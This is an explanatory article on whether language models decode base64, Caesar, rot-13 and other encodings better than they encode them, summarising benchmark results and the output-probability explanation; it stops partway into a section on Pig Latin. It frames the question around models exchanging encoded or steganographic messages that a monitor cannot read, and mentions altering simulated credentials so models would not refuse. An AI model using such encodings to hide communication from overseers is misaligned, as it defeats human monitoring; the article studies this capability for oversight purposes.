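# Can language models read encoded text better than they can write it?

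## What does a model have to do to read or write an encoding?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. These models can handle ordinary prose and, to a surprising degree, encoded text. An encoding is any rule that turns ordinary text, called the plaintext, into another string from which a reader who knows the rule can recover the plaintext. The rule may be secret, as with a private cipher, or public, as with base64, a standard way of writing computer data in printable characters. A model reads, or decodes, when it recovers the plaintext from the encoded string, and it writes, or produces, when it generates the correct encoded string from the plaintext.

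Hartmann (2024), in *LLMs Understand Base64*, gave chatbots the string `V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8=`, which is base64 for "What is 2 + 3?". The chatbots could answer the question, but sometimes they only decoded the string, refused, or replied in base64. Replying in base64 requires writing the encoding, and a model that reads an encoding well may not write it well. This matters for oversight because two models can exchange messages that an observer cannot read only if one can write the encoding and the other can read it. A monitor, which is a model or program that reads another model's inputs or outputs and flags harmful content, only has to read the encoding.

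### Tokens

Computers store "Hi!" as the numbers 72, 105 and 33, one byte per character. Anthropic's introductory lesson *Tokens* explains that a language model instead receives one number for each token, a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be anything from a single byte to a whole word. In the lesson's example, "Hi" becomes the single number 13347. You can't tell from 13347 that the token starts with an H, that it has two letters, or which bits a computer would use to store them, and the tokens with neighbouring numbers are unrelated to it.

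A token averages about four characters of English, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, but the split depends on details that a human reader skips over, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens. Rare strings break into shorter pieces than common words do, so a web address uses more tokens than a sentence of the same length.

A model's output also consists of tokens. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. The drawback of working left to right, according to course notes from Calvin University, is that the model cannot look ahead. It also cannot go back, so if it gets the third character of a base64 string wrong, the error stays and the model has to continue from it. And because the model picks tokens by their probability,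 an answer that reads like ordinary text has an advantage over one that looks like noise.

Models still know something about letters. In *SubTokenTest*, a benchmark of tasks that depend on single characters, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) describe models as inferring the spelling of tokens from patterns in their training text. They also trained simple classifiers on the internal state of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict how often each letter occurs in a string. Letter information rose steeply within the first two or three layers. There was most of it for normal words and special symbols, less for words with disguised letters, and least for strings of random letters, which look roughly like base64.

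In *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), seven models of the GPT-4o generation were better at counting letters in a single word than at locating them. On average, they counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, but found its first position only 44% of the time and its last position 32% of the time. They were worse at locating letters in longer tokens, though the correlation was modest (about −0.23 for first positions). How a word was split into tokens made little difference to counting. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether tokens explain letter-level mistakes, and these results suggest that the answer depends on whether the task requires knowing the letters' positions. Encoding a text does require this, because every letter has to come out in its place.

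### Base64 by hand

Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out the standard. The encoder takes three bytes at a time, which makes 24 bits, cuts the 24 bits into four groups of six, and reads each group as a number from 0 to 63. Each number then picks a character from a fixed alphabet: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 for 52 to 61, and finally + and /. For "Hi!" the work looks like this:

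```
characters    H          i          !
bytes         72         105        33
8-bit         01001000   01101001   00100001

6-bit         010010   000110   100100   100001
values        18       6        36       33
base64        S        G        k        h
```

In Base64, "Hi!" becomes "SGkh". If the last group has fewer than three characters, the encoder pads it with zero bits and equals signs, so "Hi" becomes "SGk=". Decoding reverses these steps. Base64 has no key, and Josefsson warns that it hides a password from view but does not protect it.

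Base64 is awkward because each letter takes eight bits and each base64 character holds six, so the boundaries don't line up. The second letter in a group of three puts its first four bits in the second base64 character and its last four in the third. "Hi!" encodes to "SGkh". Changing it to "Ho!" changes only the third character, giving "SG8h", while changing it to "Hy!" changes only the second, giving "SHkh". Adding a space before "Hi!" shifts every letter by a byte and gives "IEhpIQ==", which has none of the original characters in their old positions. A word can therefore appear in base64 in three different forms, depending on where in a group of three bytes it starts.

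An ordinary program converts text to base64 and back by regrouping bits, and neither direction is harder than the other. A language model receives token numbers instead of bits. To write base64 by rule, it has to work out the letters in each token, convert them to bytes, regroup the bits into sixes, and turn the result into output tokens, which may not line up with base64's four-character groups. It can skip some of these steps by recalling memorized encodings, because the same three characters at the start of a group always produce the same four ("foo" always becomes "Zm9v"). This works for common words but fails for a random password.

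### Other encodings

The table shows the same three characters under the other rules that researchers have tested on models.

| Encoding | "Hi!" becomes | Characters, without spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | SGkh | 4 |
| Rot-13 | Uv! | 3 |
| Hexadecimal | 48 69 21 | 6 |
| 8-bit binary | 01001000 01101001 00100001 | 24 |
| Zero-width binary | nothing visible | 24 |
| Unicode Tags | nothing visible | 3 |

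A shift cipher, also called a Caesar cipher, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "Hi!" becomes "Kl!", and the reader moves each letter three places back. Rot-13 shifts by 13, half the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the text. Reading and writing rot-13 are therefore the same operation, so the rule can't explain any difference in how well a model does them. But the model starts with ordinary text when writing and encoded text when reading. According to Hou and colleagues, enciphering means spelling a token out into letters and then substituting them, while deciphering means substituting the letters first and then assembling them into tokens, which they call inverse spelling.

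Binary and hexadecimal represent each byte directly, binary with eight digits and hexadecimal with two. Both keep the characters in order and give each its own block of digits, unlike base64, where one output character can combine bits from two neighboring letters. Binary strings get very long, though.

Unicode, the catalogue that gives every character of every script a number, includes some characters that take up no space on a screen. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested models on two encodings that use them. Zero-width binary uses one invisible character for 0 and another for 1, with eight of them for each letter. Unicode Tags are an invisible copy of the basic character set, so each letter takes only one. In both cases, a person sees nothing on the page, but the model receives the characters as part of its input.

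Steganography hides a message inside text that looks ordinary, so that an observer does not notice it. The simplest form is an acrostic, in which the first letters of successive sentences spell a word. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, found models using a less obvious form, in which a word with an even number of letters stands for 0 and a word with an odd number stands for 1. In "Some men carry old maps over the hills", the words have 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters, which gives 01110011, the byte for "s". To encode one letter this way, a model has to write eight words that fit the pattern and also make sense together.

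### Four ways to run the test

How well a model does depends heavily on what it may do before answering. In the most restrictive condition, answer only, it outputs only the encoded or decoded string, so all the regrouping has to happen inside the network. *Base64Bench*, a 2025 benchmark from the MATS research programme, used this condition, except that GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning because OpenAI's interface does not let users switch its reasoning off completely.

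If a model is allowed to write out its steps, it can spell the word, list the bytes and do the sums in text, using each line as input for the next. Reasoning models do this without being asked, in tokens that OpenAI bills as output but does not show in the answer. The amount of working affects accuracy. Hou and colleagues found that, on a mix of Morse code and Caesar cipher tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini got 14% of answers exactly right on a low reasoning setting and 38% on a high one.

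With code execution, the model writes and runs a short program. One line of Python converts base64 in either direction, so the test measures whether the model recognises the encoding and calls the right function more than whether it can do the conversion itself. For this reason, Graves ran the same five models with and without a Python tool.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. This changes the model, so a score after fine-tuning shows what the model could learn, which may be well beyond what it could do before. For example, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) report in *StochasTok* that existing models improved at letter-level tasks, such as counting letters, after further training on text whose tokens were randomly split into smaller pieces.

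### Scores and the read-write gap

Exact match counts an answer only if every character is right. Two other scores give credit for near misses. Both start from the Levenshtein distance *d*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the answer into the correct text:

Character error rate = *d* / length of the correct text

Levenshtein similarity = 1 − *d* / length of the longer of the two strings

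The base64 form of the earlier example, "What is 2 + 3?", has 20 characters. If a model writes `V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMj8=`, with a "j" where the "z" should be, the string decodes to "What is 2 + 2?". Its exact-match score is zero, but its character error rate is 1/20, or 5%, and its similarity is 0.95, which sounds close to perfect despite the changed question.

Exact-match and similarity scores can differ widely. GPT-5 got only 40% of the cipher tasks in *SubTokenTest* exactly right, but its answers had an average similarity of 0.96. In *Base64Bench*, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave a perfect answer 75.9% of the time and an answer with a similarity of at least 0.95 in 91.6% of cases. Exact match matters more for a password, which is useless with one wrong letter, than for a sentence, which can still be understood.

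Another measure, end-to-end recovery, has one model encode a message and another decode it, and checks only the decoded message. It is the natural test of whether two models can communicate, but Tailor and colleagues point out that a failure does not show whether the error occurred in encoding or decoding. Success is also ambiguous, because the second model may restore a familiar phrase that the first encoded slightly wrong.

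Separating the two skills takes a separate score for each. The read-write gap is the difference:

Read-write gap = accuracy at decoding − accuracy at producing

A model that decodes 80 of 100 strings correctly and produces 65 of the same 100 has a gap of 15 percentage points. A negative gap means the model writes better than it reads.

Reading and writing have to be tested on the same texts, because common phrases are far easier than random keys. A reading test on phrases and a writing test on keys would mostly measure that difference. *Base64Bench* avoids this by using the same 1,700 texts in both directions. The two tasks also have to be inverses of each other, and a pair of tasks in *SubTokenTest* shows why. One asks a model to write out, letter by letter, how a word appears as someone types it, and the other asks for the final text after a series of keystrokes. DeepSeek-V3 scored 86%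 on the first and 0% on the second, but only the second involves backspaces, so the gap doesn't show that the model writes better than it reads.

Reading and writing also have to be tested under the same conditions. A model that could use a Python tool to write but had to read with answer only would seem better at writing because of the tool. Scoring rules can also bias the comparison, as they do slightly in *Base64Bench*. The benchmark decodes the model's base64 and compares the result with the original text, giving zero if the string will not decode. Dropping a single character can be enough to cause this, even if the rest is correct. Reading answers face no such penalty. The rule does not affect perfect answers, so exact match is the safer score for comparing the two directions on that benchmark.

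Exact-match scoring also favors reading over writing, because encoded strings are usually longer than their plaintext and give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each character wrong 1% of the time, independently, in both plaintext and encoded text. It would write a 100-character plaintext without error 37% of the time, the 136 characters of its base64 form 25% of the time, and the 800 digits of its binary form about 0.03% of the time. Real models write tokens and their mistakes cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but even a model with the same error rate in both directions would show some gap in exact-match scores.

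## Do models read base64 and simple ciphers better than they write them?

Most models read base64 better than they write it, although part of the gap arises because encoded text is longer. The evidence on Caesar ciphers is harder to interpret. In the main comparison, the model worked through the letters one by one when reading but not when writing. Under a stricter prompt, the result depends on which score is used.

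### Base64

*Base64Bench* grew out of a chance observation. Its author was using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to write fictional transcripts of misbehaving AI agents. In one transcript, Gemini wrote a short data record in base64 without running any code. When the author decoded the string, most of the record was intact, but it had a hyphen in place of an underscore and many wrong characters in a long random key.

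To measure the ability properly, the author generated 50 examples of each of 34 types of text, ranging from common words, error messages and web addresses to cryptographic keys. Each model had to encode and decode all 1,700 texts without reasoning or tools. Models often refuse to handle anything that looks like a real credential, so the author changed the formats slightly, for example by starting simulated Amazon access keys with OCTO instead of AKIA. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 still refused the task or triggered output filters so often that the author left them out, but the author suspected they would have scored highest.

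Most models read encoded text better than they wrote it, and the difference was large for GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With reading and writing combined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a perfect answer 75.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7%, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, 65.8%.

Four models wrote better than they read: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B could handle little beyond common words, so its result means little. Sonnet 4's result matters more because it was the best writer in the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it overall only because it read better. So two of the best models, both from the same company, had gaps in opposite directions, which suggests that training can make either reading or writing easier.

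The clearest figures are for random strings of about 130 characters, the length of a JSON web token, which websites use to keep people logged in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 42% of them perfectly and read 58%. With 50 strings of this type, that is 21 against 29. Some of the difference comes from length, since 130 characters of plaintext become 176 characters of base64. If the model made independent mistakes at the same rate per character in both directions, its 58% at reading would correspond to this score at writing:

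0.58^(176/130) ≈ 0.48

Length alone would then explain 10 of the 16 percentage points. The other six amount to three strings, which could easily be chance.

This calculation is rough because real mistakes cluster. At the same error rate, the model would read a random text of 1,700 characters perfectly about once in 1,200 attempts. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly read one of the 50 simulated private SSH keys, which are about that long. It was the only model to correctly read any random string of 800 characters or more. No model wrote a private key correctly, and the longest random string any model wrote correctly was about 800 characters.

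Random strings also help show whether models apply the rule or remember examples. Llama 3.1 8B could write some common words in base64 but no random strings, as one would expect if it had memorized the words' encodings. The larger models wrote strings that cannot have appeared in their training text, so they must have applied at least part of the rule.

The benchmark gives zero to any written answer that does not decode, which makes near misses in writing look worse than they are. A model that drops one character from a 176-character base64 string can get the same score as one that writes nonsense. But if it drops one letter out of 130 when reading, its similarity score is still 0.99.

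Even when a model's base64 string decodes, one wrong character can produce two wrong letters in the decoded text, because some base64 characters hold bits from two letters. For example, if a model encodes "Hi!" as SXkh instead of SGkh, the string decodes to "Iy!".

Neither problem affects exact match. The author considered comparing the text in base64 instead, but decided to penalize broken strings heavily because it is hard to know how much information someone could still recover from them.

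*Base64Bench* dates from October 2025, and newer models read base64 almost perfectly. In October 2026, Tailor and colleagues gave a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model 87 texts containing base64 strings, and the models recovered 86, 87 and 87 of the messages. With hexadecimal, they recovered 53, 55 and 55 of 56. This part of the study tested only reading. When a model reads nearly everything correctly, the gap between its reading and writing depends almost entirely on how well it writes.

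### Caesar ciphers

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, wanted a test that models could not pass by recalling answers from training. They chose the Caesar cipher because new texts for it are easy to generate. Their test has 25 English phrases, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 nonsense phrases, such as "olksad twuqwej", with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Both Llama 3.1 models and the smaller of the two Qwen2.5 models got nothing exactly right, so the results come mainly from GPT-4o, which Musawi and Lu tested in December 2024.

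The first prompt gave the task and the shift but left the form of the answer open. GPT-4o's exact-match scores were:

| Text | Direction | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Reading | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| English | Writing | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonsense | Reading | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Nonsense | Writing | 4% | 0% | 4% |

On English phrases with a shift of 6, the gap is 80 percentage points. But GPT-4o stated what each letter became before giving its answer when reading, and gave only the answer when writing. It decoded "muuj jkkjy hxotm pue" into "good deeds bring joy" in 17 correct steps, but when asked to encode the same phrase, it wrote "muut jkkjy hxotm puze" without any steps. Musawi and Lu suggest that its training consisted mainly of decoding tasks. Whatever the reason, the table compares reading with steps to writing without them, so it can't show which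 is harder under equal conditions.

Memorization also affects the scores. A shift of 3 is the most common version of the cipher on the web, and the only shift at which GPT-4o wrote any English phrases correctly under this prompt. At that shift, it scored 64% on English phrases but 4% on nonsense phrases, which it could not have memorized.

#### When two scores disagree

Another prompt allowed only the answer, so the conditions for reading and writing were the same. On English phrases with shifts of 6, 9 and 12, GPT-4o wrote more accurately than it read, as measured by character error rate (0.30 for writing and 0.55 for reading).

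Musawi and Lu then added 50 solved examples to the prompt. GPT-4o now read 24% of the phrases perfectly and wrote 8% perfectly, so it was better at reading by exact match. On the same answers, its character error rate was still lower for writing (0.40) than for reading (0.58).

The exact-match score and the character error rate can disagree because mistakes differ in size. Suppose a model reads two phrases of 20 characters. It gets the first right and turns the second into a different phrase with 16 wrong characters. Its exact-match score is 50%, and its average character error rate is 40%. When it writes the same two phrases, it gets two characters wrong in each. Its exact-match score is zero, but its character error rate is 10%.

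GPT-4o's results follow this pattern. Perfect answers have no character errors, so all of the error comes from the imperfect ones. Dividing by the share of imperfect answers gives their average error rate:

Reading: 0.58 / 0.76 ≈ 0.77

Writing: 0.40 / 0.92 ≈ 0.44

When GPT-4o decoded a phrase incorrectly, it got most of the phrase wrong, whereas its incorrect encodings were more than half right. The difference appeared early in the answers. Given the solved examples, GPT-4o got the second character right in 91% of encodings but only 55% of decodings, and the third in 75% of encodings and 44% of decodings.

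A likely reason is that a model can misread an encoded phrase as other English words. In one case with the open prompt, GPT-4o correctly worked out the letters r, a, k, i, b and o, but then wrote the English word "ranker" instead of the made-up word "rakibo". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had already found that GPT-4 replaced unusual words with likelier ones when it decoded rot-13. When a model encodes a phrase, the correct output looks like nonsense, so there is no similar, familiar phrase to replace it.

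Small writing mistakes may not matter much to a reader. GPT-4o's faulty "muut jkkjy hxotm puze" decodes to "goon deeds bring joty", and most people could guess the original from that. A fluent but different phrase would give the reader no clue to the original.

The exact error rates are somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables do not fully agree. The average character error rate for the answer-only prompt is 0.51 in the overall results, but the average of 0.55 and 0.30, which cover the same phrases and shifts, is about 0.42. The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size, because models did better at writing than reading on character error rate, both with and without examples, and on the scores for individual characters.

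#### Knowing the rule and applying it

GPT-4o made mistakes even when it had written out the cipher correctly. A third prompt asked the model to write a lookup table, showing which letter replaces which, before answering. Nearly all of its tables were in a valid format, and their letter pairs were correct, but with a shift of 9, only 2% of its final answers were right.

A fourth prompt asked GPT-4o to write a Python function and then give the answer, without letting it run the function. Every function worked when Musawi and Lu ran it, for every shift and both kinds of text. But GPT-4o's answers were no better than with the other prompts. It could write the rule as a table or a program and still fail to apply it to a phrase of 20 characters.

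Writing out the steps does not always help either. In February 2025, Musawi and Lu tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on the nonsense phrase "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. It decoded the phrase correctly, after repeatedly doubting its answer because the result was not English. They then asked it five times to encode the phrase, and it never produced the correct answer, "udnler coptzh". Four attempts swapped two neighboring letters, as in "copthz", and the fifth had one wrong letter.

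DeepSeek-R1 could work out the letters correctly in its reasoning and then get them wrong in the final string. Unlike the GPT-4o table, this example compares reading and writing when the model used reasoning for both, and reading was still more accurate. But the example involves only one phrase, and all five failures were close, with an average character error rate of about 14%, ignoring capitalization.

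QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, had more trouble with reading. It wrote one of the 25 nonsense phrases correctly with a shift of 3 and read none of them. Like DeepSeek-R1, it treated answers that were not English words as possible mistakes, and it often reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before settling on an answer. Nonsense phrases cause this problem in reading but not in writing, because encoded text looks like nonsense even when the original is English.

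### Translating an encoding and using it

A model that can translate an encoding may still be unable to reason in it. GPT-4o, for example, becomes much worse at addition when it has to reason in base64. *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn unfamiliar languages from examples in a prompt, cites Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models could not reason consistently in text enciphered with a simple shift cipher, even when they had its rules.

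A chatbot that receives "What is 2 + 3?" in base64 only has to read the encoding, because it can solve the sum and answer "5" in ordinary text. To reason in base64, it has to write each step in the encoding and read it back before writing the next, so an early mistake can spoil every later step. If a model wrote each line correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would write ten lines without a mistake only about 35% of the time. A weakness in writing can therefore make long reasoning in an encoding unreliable even if it hardly affects short replies.

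A high reading score on base64 or a known Caesar shift is weak evidence that a model can break a cipher whose rule it doesn't know. In the tests above, the model either knew the rule already or got it from the prompt. *Rashid* tested a harder task, in which a model had to translate text enciphered by replacing each letter with another, without knowing the replacements or the original language. When the texts were in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed that they were in English. Its translations were unrelated to the originals and scored 23 on a measure of overlapping character sequences, slightly below the 26 of a baseline that gave the model no help.

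### Tests from 2026

Few tests from 2026 score reading and writing separately. *GardenBench* (2026), a small set of tests meant for daily use, includes ciphers but tests only decoding. Some of its hidden words are deliberately misspelled, so a model gets no credit if it guesses the familiar word instead of applying the rule, as GPT-4o did with "ranker".

Other tests include both directions but combine them in their main results. Hou and colleagues do this even though they set enciphering and deciphering as separate tasks. An earlier paper, *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), reports combined encoding and decoding scores for GPT-4 of 92% for base64 and 54% for the Caesar cipher.

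*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) studies when a model needs a tool, not whether encoding or decoding is harder, so it mixes the two kinds of task. Two of its printed examples are also wrong. It decodes "NWTPYE" with a shift of 11 as "CIPHER", but the correct answer is "CLIENT". It also decodes "KFPQA" as "HELLO" under a cipher that replaces each letter consistently, which is impossible because the two Ls would be encoded as different letters, P and Q. Anyone using these tasks to compare how well models read and write encoded text would have to check the answers first.

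The test that most carefully separates reading from writing uses compression algorithms instead of ciphers. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) tested 15 models with 1 to 33 billion parameters on four algorithms that shorten text without losing information. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaab" into a list recording three a's and one b. The models had to predict the compressed form from the text and the text from the compressed form.

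The models did each task twice, once with the program for that direction and once with the program for the opposite direction, which they had to invert. This design separates two possible causes of a gap. If a model reads well with the decompression program but badly with the compression program, it has trouble working out the inverse rule. If it reads badly with both, it has trouble carrying out the rule even when the rule is given.

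Maveli and colleagues found that models often passed the separate tasks but failed the full round trip, even with run-length encoding. Training the models on worked examples of the programs running, or asking them to review their own answers, helped only modestly. Separate scores for reading and writing can obscure these failures because a round trip succeeds only if the model does both correctly on the same text. A model that reads 80 of 100 texts correctly and writes 65 could do both correctly on anywhere from 45 to 65 of them, depending on how much its mistakes overlap.

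## Why would reading be easier than writing?

The rule behind an encoding often doesn't explain why a model would read it better than write it. Rot-13 is the clearest case, because the same procedure enciphers and deciphers. Yet GPT-4 deciphered 51% of ordinary English sentences without a mistake and enciphered only 21% without one. For its predecessor, GPT-3.5, the figures were 21% and 2%.

These results come from *Embers of Autoregression*, in which five Princeton researchers tested the June 2023 versions of both models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) later published it in *PNAS* as *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Current models score far higher, but the study's explanation of the gap is still the most developed.

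Reversing the order of the words in a sentence is also its own inverse, and here the gap was smaller for GPT-4. It restored 97% of reversed sentences and reversed 86% of normal ones, while GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%. The usual instructions for rot-13 are to encipher by counting forward through the alphabet and decipher by counting backward. Counting forward is more familiar, so this slight difference should make writing easier.

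### Output probability

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token in text from the web, so it becomes good at producing strings that are likely to appear in ordinary text. The researchers argue that this tendency persists even in tasks with only one right answer, where it should make no difference. This would make decoding easier than encoding, because the right answer is English when a model decodes and almost always looks like noise when it encodes.

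They state the argument with Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory. The model has to find the output with the highest probability given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate answer fits the text in the prompt. The prior, P(output), also called the output probability, measures how likely the candidate is as ordinary text, regardless of the task. If a model applied rot-13 without error, every wrong answer would have a likelihood of zero, and the prior would change nothing. A real model's mapping is uncertain for some letters, so several candidates remain possible and the prior helps to choose between them.

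Suppose a sentence would normally end in "their own". Rot-13 turns "own" into "bja" and "owl" into "bjy". The numbers in the table are invented, with the likelihood first and the prior second. When the model reads "bja" or writes "own", it is slightly mistaken about the last letter, so the wrong answer fits better than the right one. When it reads "bjy", it has the letters right.

| Task | Right answer | Rival | Model's choice |
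|---|---|---|---|
| Read "bja" | own: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | owl: 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 | own (right) |
| Write "own" | bja: 0.4 × 0.000001 = 0.0000004 | bjy: 0.5 × 0.000001 = 0.0000005 | bjy (wrong) |
| Read "bjy" | owl: 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 | own: 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | own (wrong) |

If a model reading ROT13 mistakes "bja" for "owl", its prior over English words corrects the mistake, because "own" is far more likely in that context. When the model writes ROT13, "bja" and "bjy" both look like random letters, so the prior doesn't correct a mix-up between them. The prior also causes errors in reading when the text really does say "bjy", because the model replaces the correct but unusual "owl" with the more familiar "own".

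*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the argument as a computational-level analysis, which predicts a system's behavior from the problem it learned to solve. This kind of analysis does not specify the mechanism, and the researchers do not claim that a model calculates a likelihood and a prior separately.

### The price of a plausible answer

To test whether models replace odd words, the researchers changed one word in each sentence to an unlikely but grammatical one within two letter edits of the original. They enciphered the sentences with rot-13 and asked the models to decode them. Both models gave the original word more often than the odd one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own" in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?"

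The less a model knows about a cipher, the more its answer depends on its prior about what text is likely, so a fluent answer is weak evidence that the model has decoded anything. When GPT-4 decoded text with a shift of 10, its answers were on average 68 edits away from the correct sentence, compared with 3 for rot-13. Some of its shift-10 answers were famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

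Words in the prompt can also influence the answer. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into "This decryption was engineered by the programming language". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", but the instructions had mentioned ciphers, which made "decryption" more likely.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) still found the effect in o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering.

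### Likely and unlikely sentences

If output probability causes the gap, the gap should shrink when the plaintext is unlikely, because the model then gets little help from its prior when reading. *Embers of Autoregression* compares reading and writing only for likely sentences, but it also includes the figures for unlikely ones.

The researchers took 100 sentences from GlobalVoices, a news site, and replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length. They then shuffled the result, leaving the first and last words in place. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's rot-13 scores were:

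| Sentences | Reading | Writing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 21% | 30 points |
| Altered and shuffled | 13% | 11% | 2 points |

Each score is based on 100 sentences, so the standard error of the gap between reading and writing is about 6 points for original sentences and 5 points for shuffled ones. The 30-point gap on original sentences is clearly real, but the 2-point gap on shuffled ones could be zero. The odds of a correct answer were 3.9 times as high for reading as for writing on the original sentences and only 1.2 times as high on the shuffled ones, so the change isn't explained by low scores leaving less room for a gap.

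Writing got worse too, though by much less. GPT-4 enciphered 21% of the original sentences correctly, 10% after the researchers replaced some words, and 11% after they then shuffled the words. Its accuracy therefore depended on which words it had to encipher but not on their order. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 had partly memorized the rot-13 forms of common words, so that "time" would be easier to encipher than "emit". This also means that some encoded text is more probable to a model than the rest. A model that has seen plenty of rot-13 should assign a higher probability to "gur", the enciphered form of "the", than to three random letters.

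GPT-4 was better at restoring reversed sentences than at reversing them itself, but the opposite may be true for less probable sentences, which were made by shuffling the originals. It restored 97% of the original sentences but only 53% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse sentences itself, it scored 86% on the original ones, and probability had no significant effect on its score. With 100 sentences, a fall to 53% would have been significant, so it probably scored higher than that on the shuffled ones.

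The prior can explain this as well. A shuffled sentence is often close to a more natural one, and GPT-4 wrote the more natural one instead. For example, it should have written "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings" but wrote "True, not was he totally pleased with the paintings". A sentence written backward is too far from normal English for this to happen. Output probability therefore predicts better reading only when the plaintext is likely, and can predict worse reading when the plaintext is slightly odd.

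### Random strings in base64

In *Base64Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters perfectly but encoded only 42% perfectly. Output probability can't explain this gap, because random plaintext looks as much like noise as its encoded form.

Some of this gap arises because base64 is longer than the text it encodes. If mistakes were independent and equally common per character in both directions, the extra length alone would lower the writing score to about 48%. The observed 42% corresponds to one mistake in about 200 characters when writing, compared with one in about 240 when reading, which is a small difference in skill.

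The assumption that mistakes are independent is a strong one. If some strings are harder than others, mistakes cluster in the hard ones, and the extra length lowers the score less. If the model tends to get each group of three letters entirely right or entirely wrong, length has no effect, since both versions of the string have 44 groups. With equal skill, the writing score would therefore be between 48% and 58%, so length explains at most ten of the 16 points.

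The remaining 6 to 16 points may be due to chance. With only 50 strings of this type, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so even the full gap could be chance. A test would need about 540 strings in each direction for a six-point difference to be twice its standard error.

The base64 conversion rule doesn't make reading easier either. Decoding a letter always takes two base64 characters, while half of the base64 characters can be encoded from a single letter, so writing should be slightly easier per character.

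### When one direction is harder

Some encodings take different amounts of work to read and write, and this difference can matter more than how probable the output is. Maveli and colleagues tested models on arithmetic coding, which compresses a text into a single decimal number. QwQ-32B compressed 27.6% of texts correctly in at least one of five attempts, but recovered only 2.3% of the texts from their compressed form.

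Some of the plaintexts were repeated characters or random-looking strings, but many were sentences, logs, tables and configuration files, which look more like ordinary text than a long decimal does. For those, output probability should have favored reading. But to decode the number, a model has to repeatedly find the narrow interval that contains it, and a small arithmetic error gives the wrong character. The scoring also favored writing, because a decimal counted as correct if it was within 0.001, while a recovered text had to match apart from capitalization and surrounding spaces.

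Huffman coding, which gives common characters shorter bit patterns, produced the opposite result. None of the 15 models wrote any text correctly, while QwQ-32B read 7.9% of texts correctly. Writing requires a model to count the characters, work out a code from the counts and apply it. A model can read the compressed text by looking up each bit pattern in a table that comes with it.

Maveli and colleagues write that decoding beat encoding in most cases, but their figures are more evenly split. When the models had the program for the task, whether encoding or decoding, encoding scored higher in 22 of the 60 combinations of model and algorithm, and decoding in 18. The other 20 were ties, mostly at zero. The compression results therefore offer little evidence that models generally read encoded text better than they write it.

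### Practice in each direction

Models also do better at tasks that are common in their training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, although the task is no harder. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others.

If training text contains more examples of decoding than of encoding, that alone could make models better at reading than writing. The study's sorting tests show that more practice in one direction can make a model much better at that direction. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

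The researchers counted how often each shift appears on the web, but not how often people encode and decode. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o saw mainly decoding tasks in training, though they had no data to check this. The kind of document may also matter. People use rot-13 on forums to hide puzzle hints, so the plaintext may never appear beside the encoded text. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in explanations of ciphers, which are more likely to show both versions. This could be why GPT-4 decoded them better than rot-13, even though rot-13 is the most common of the three.

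#### Pig Latin

Pig Latin gives the best evidence that rarity affects reading and writing differently. It moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its variants differ only in their rule for words that begin with a vowel, so "in" becomes "inway", "inay", "inyay" or "inhay", depending on the variant.

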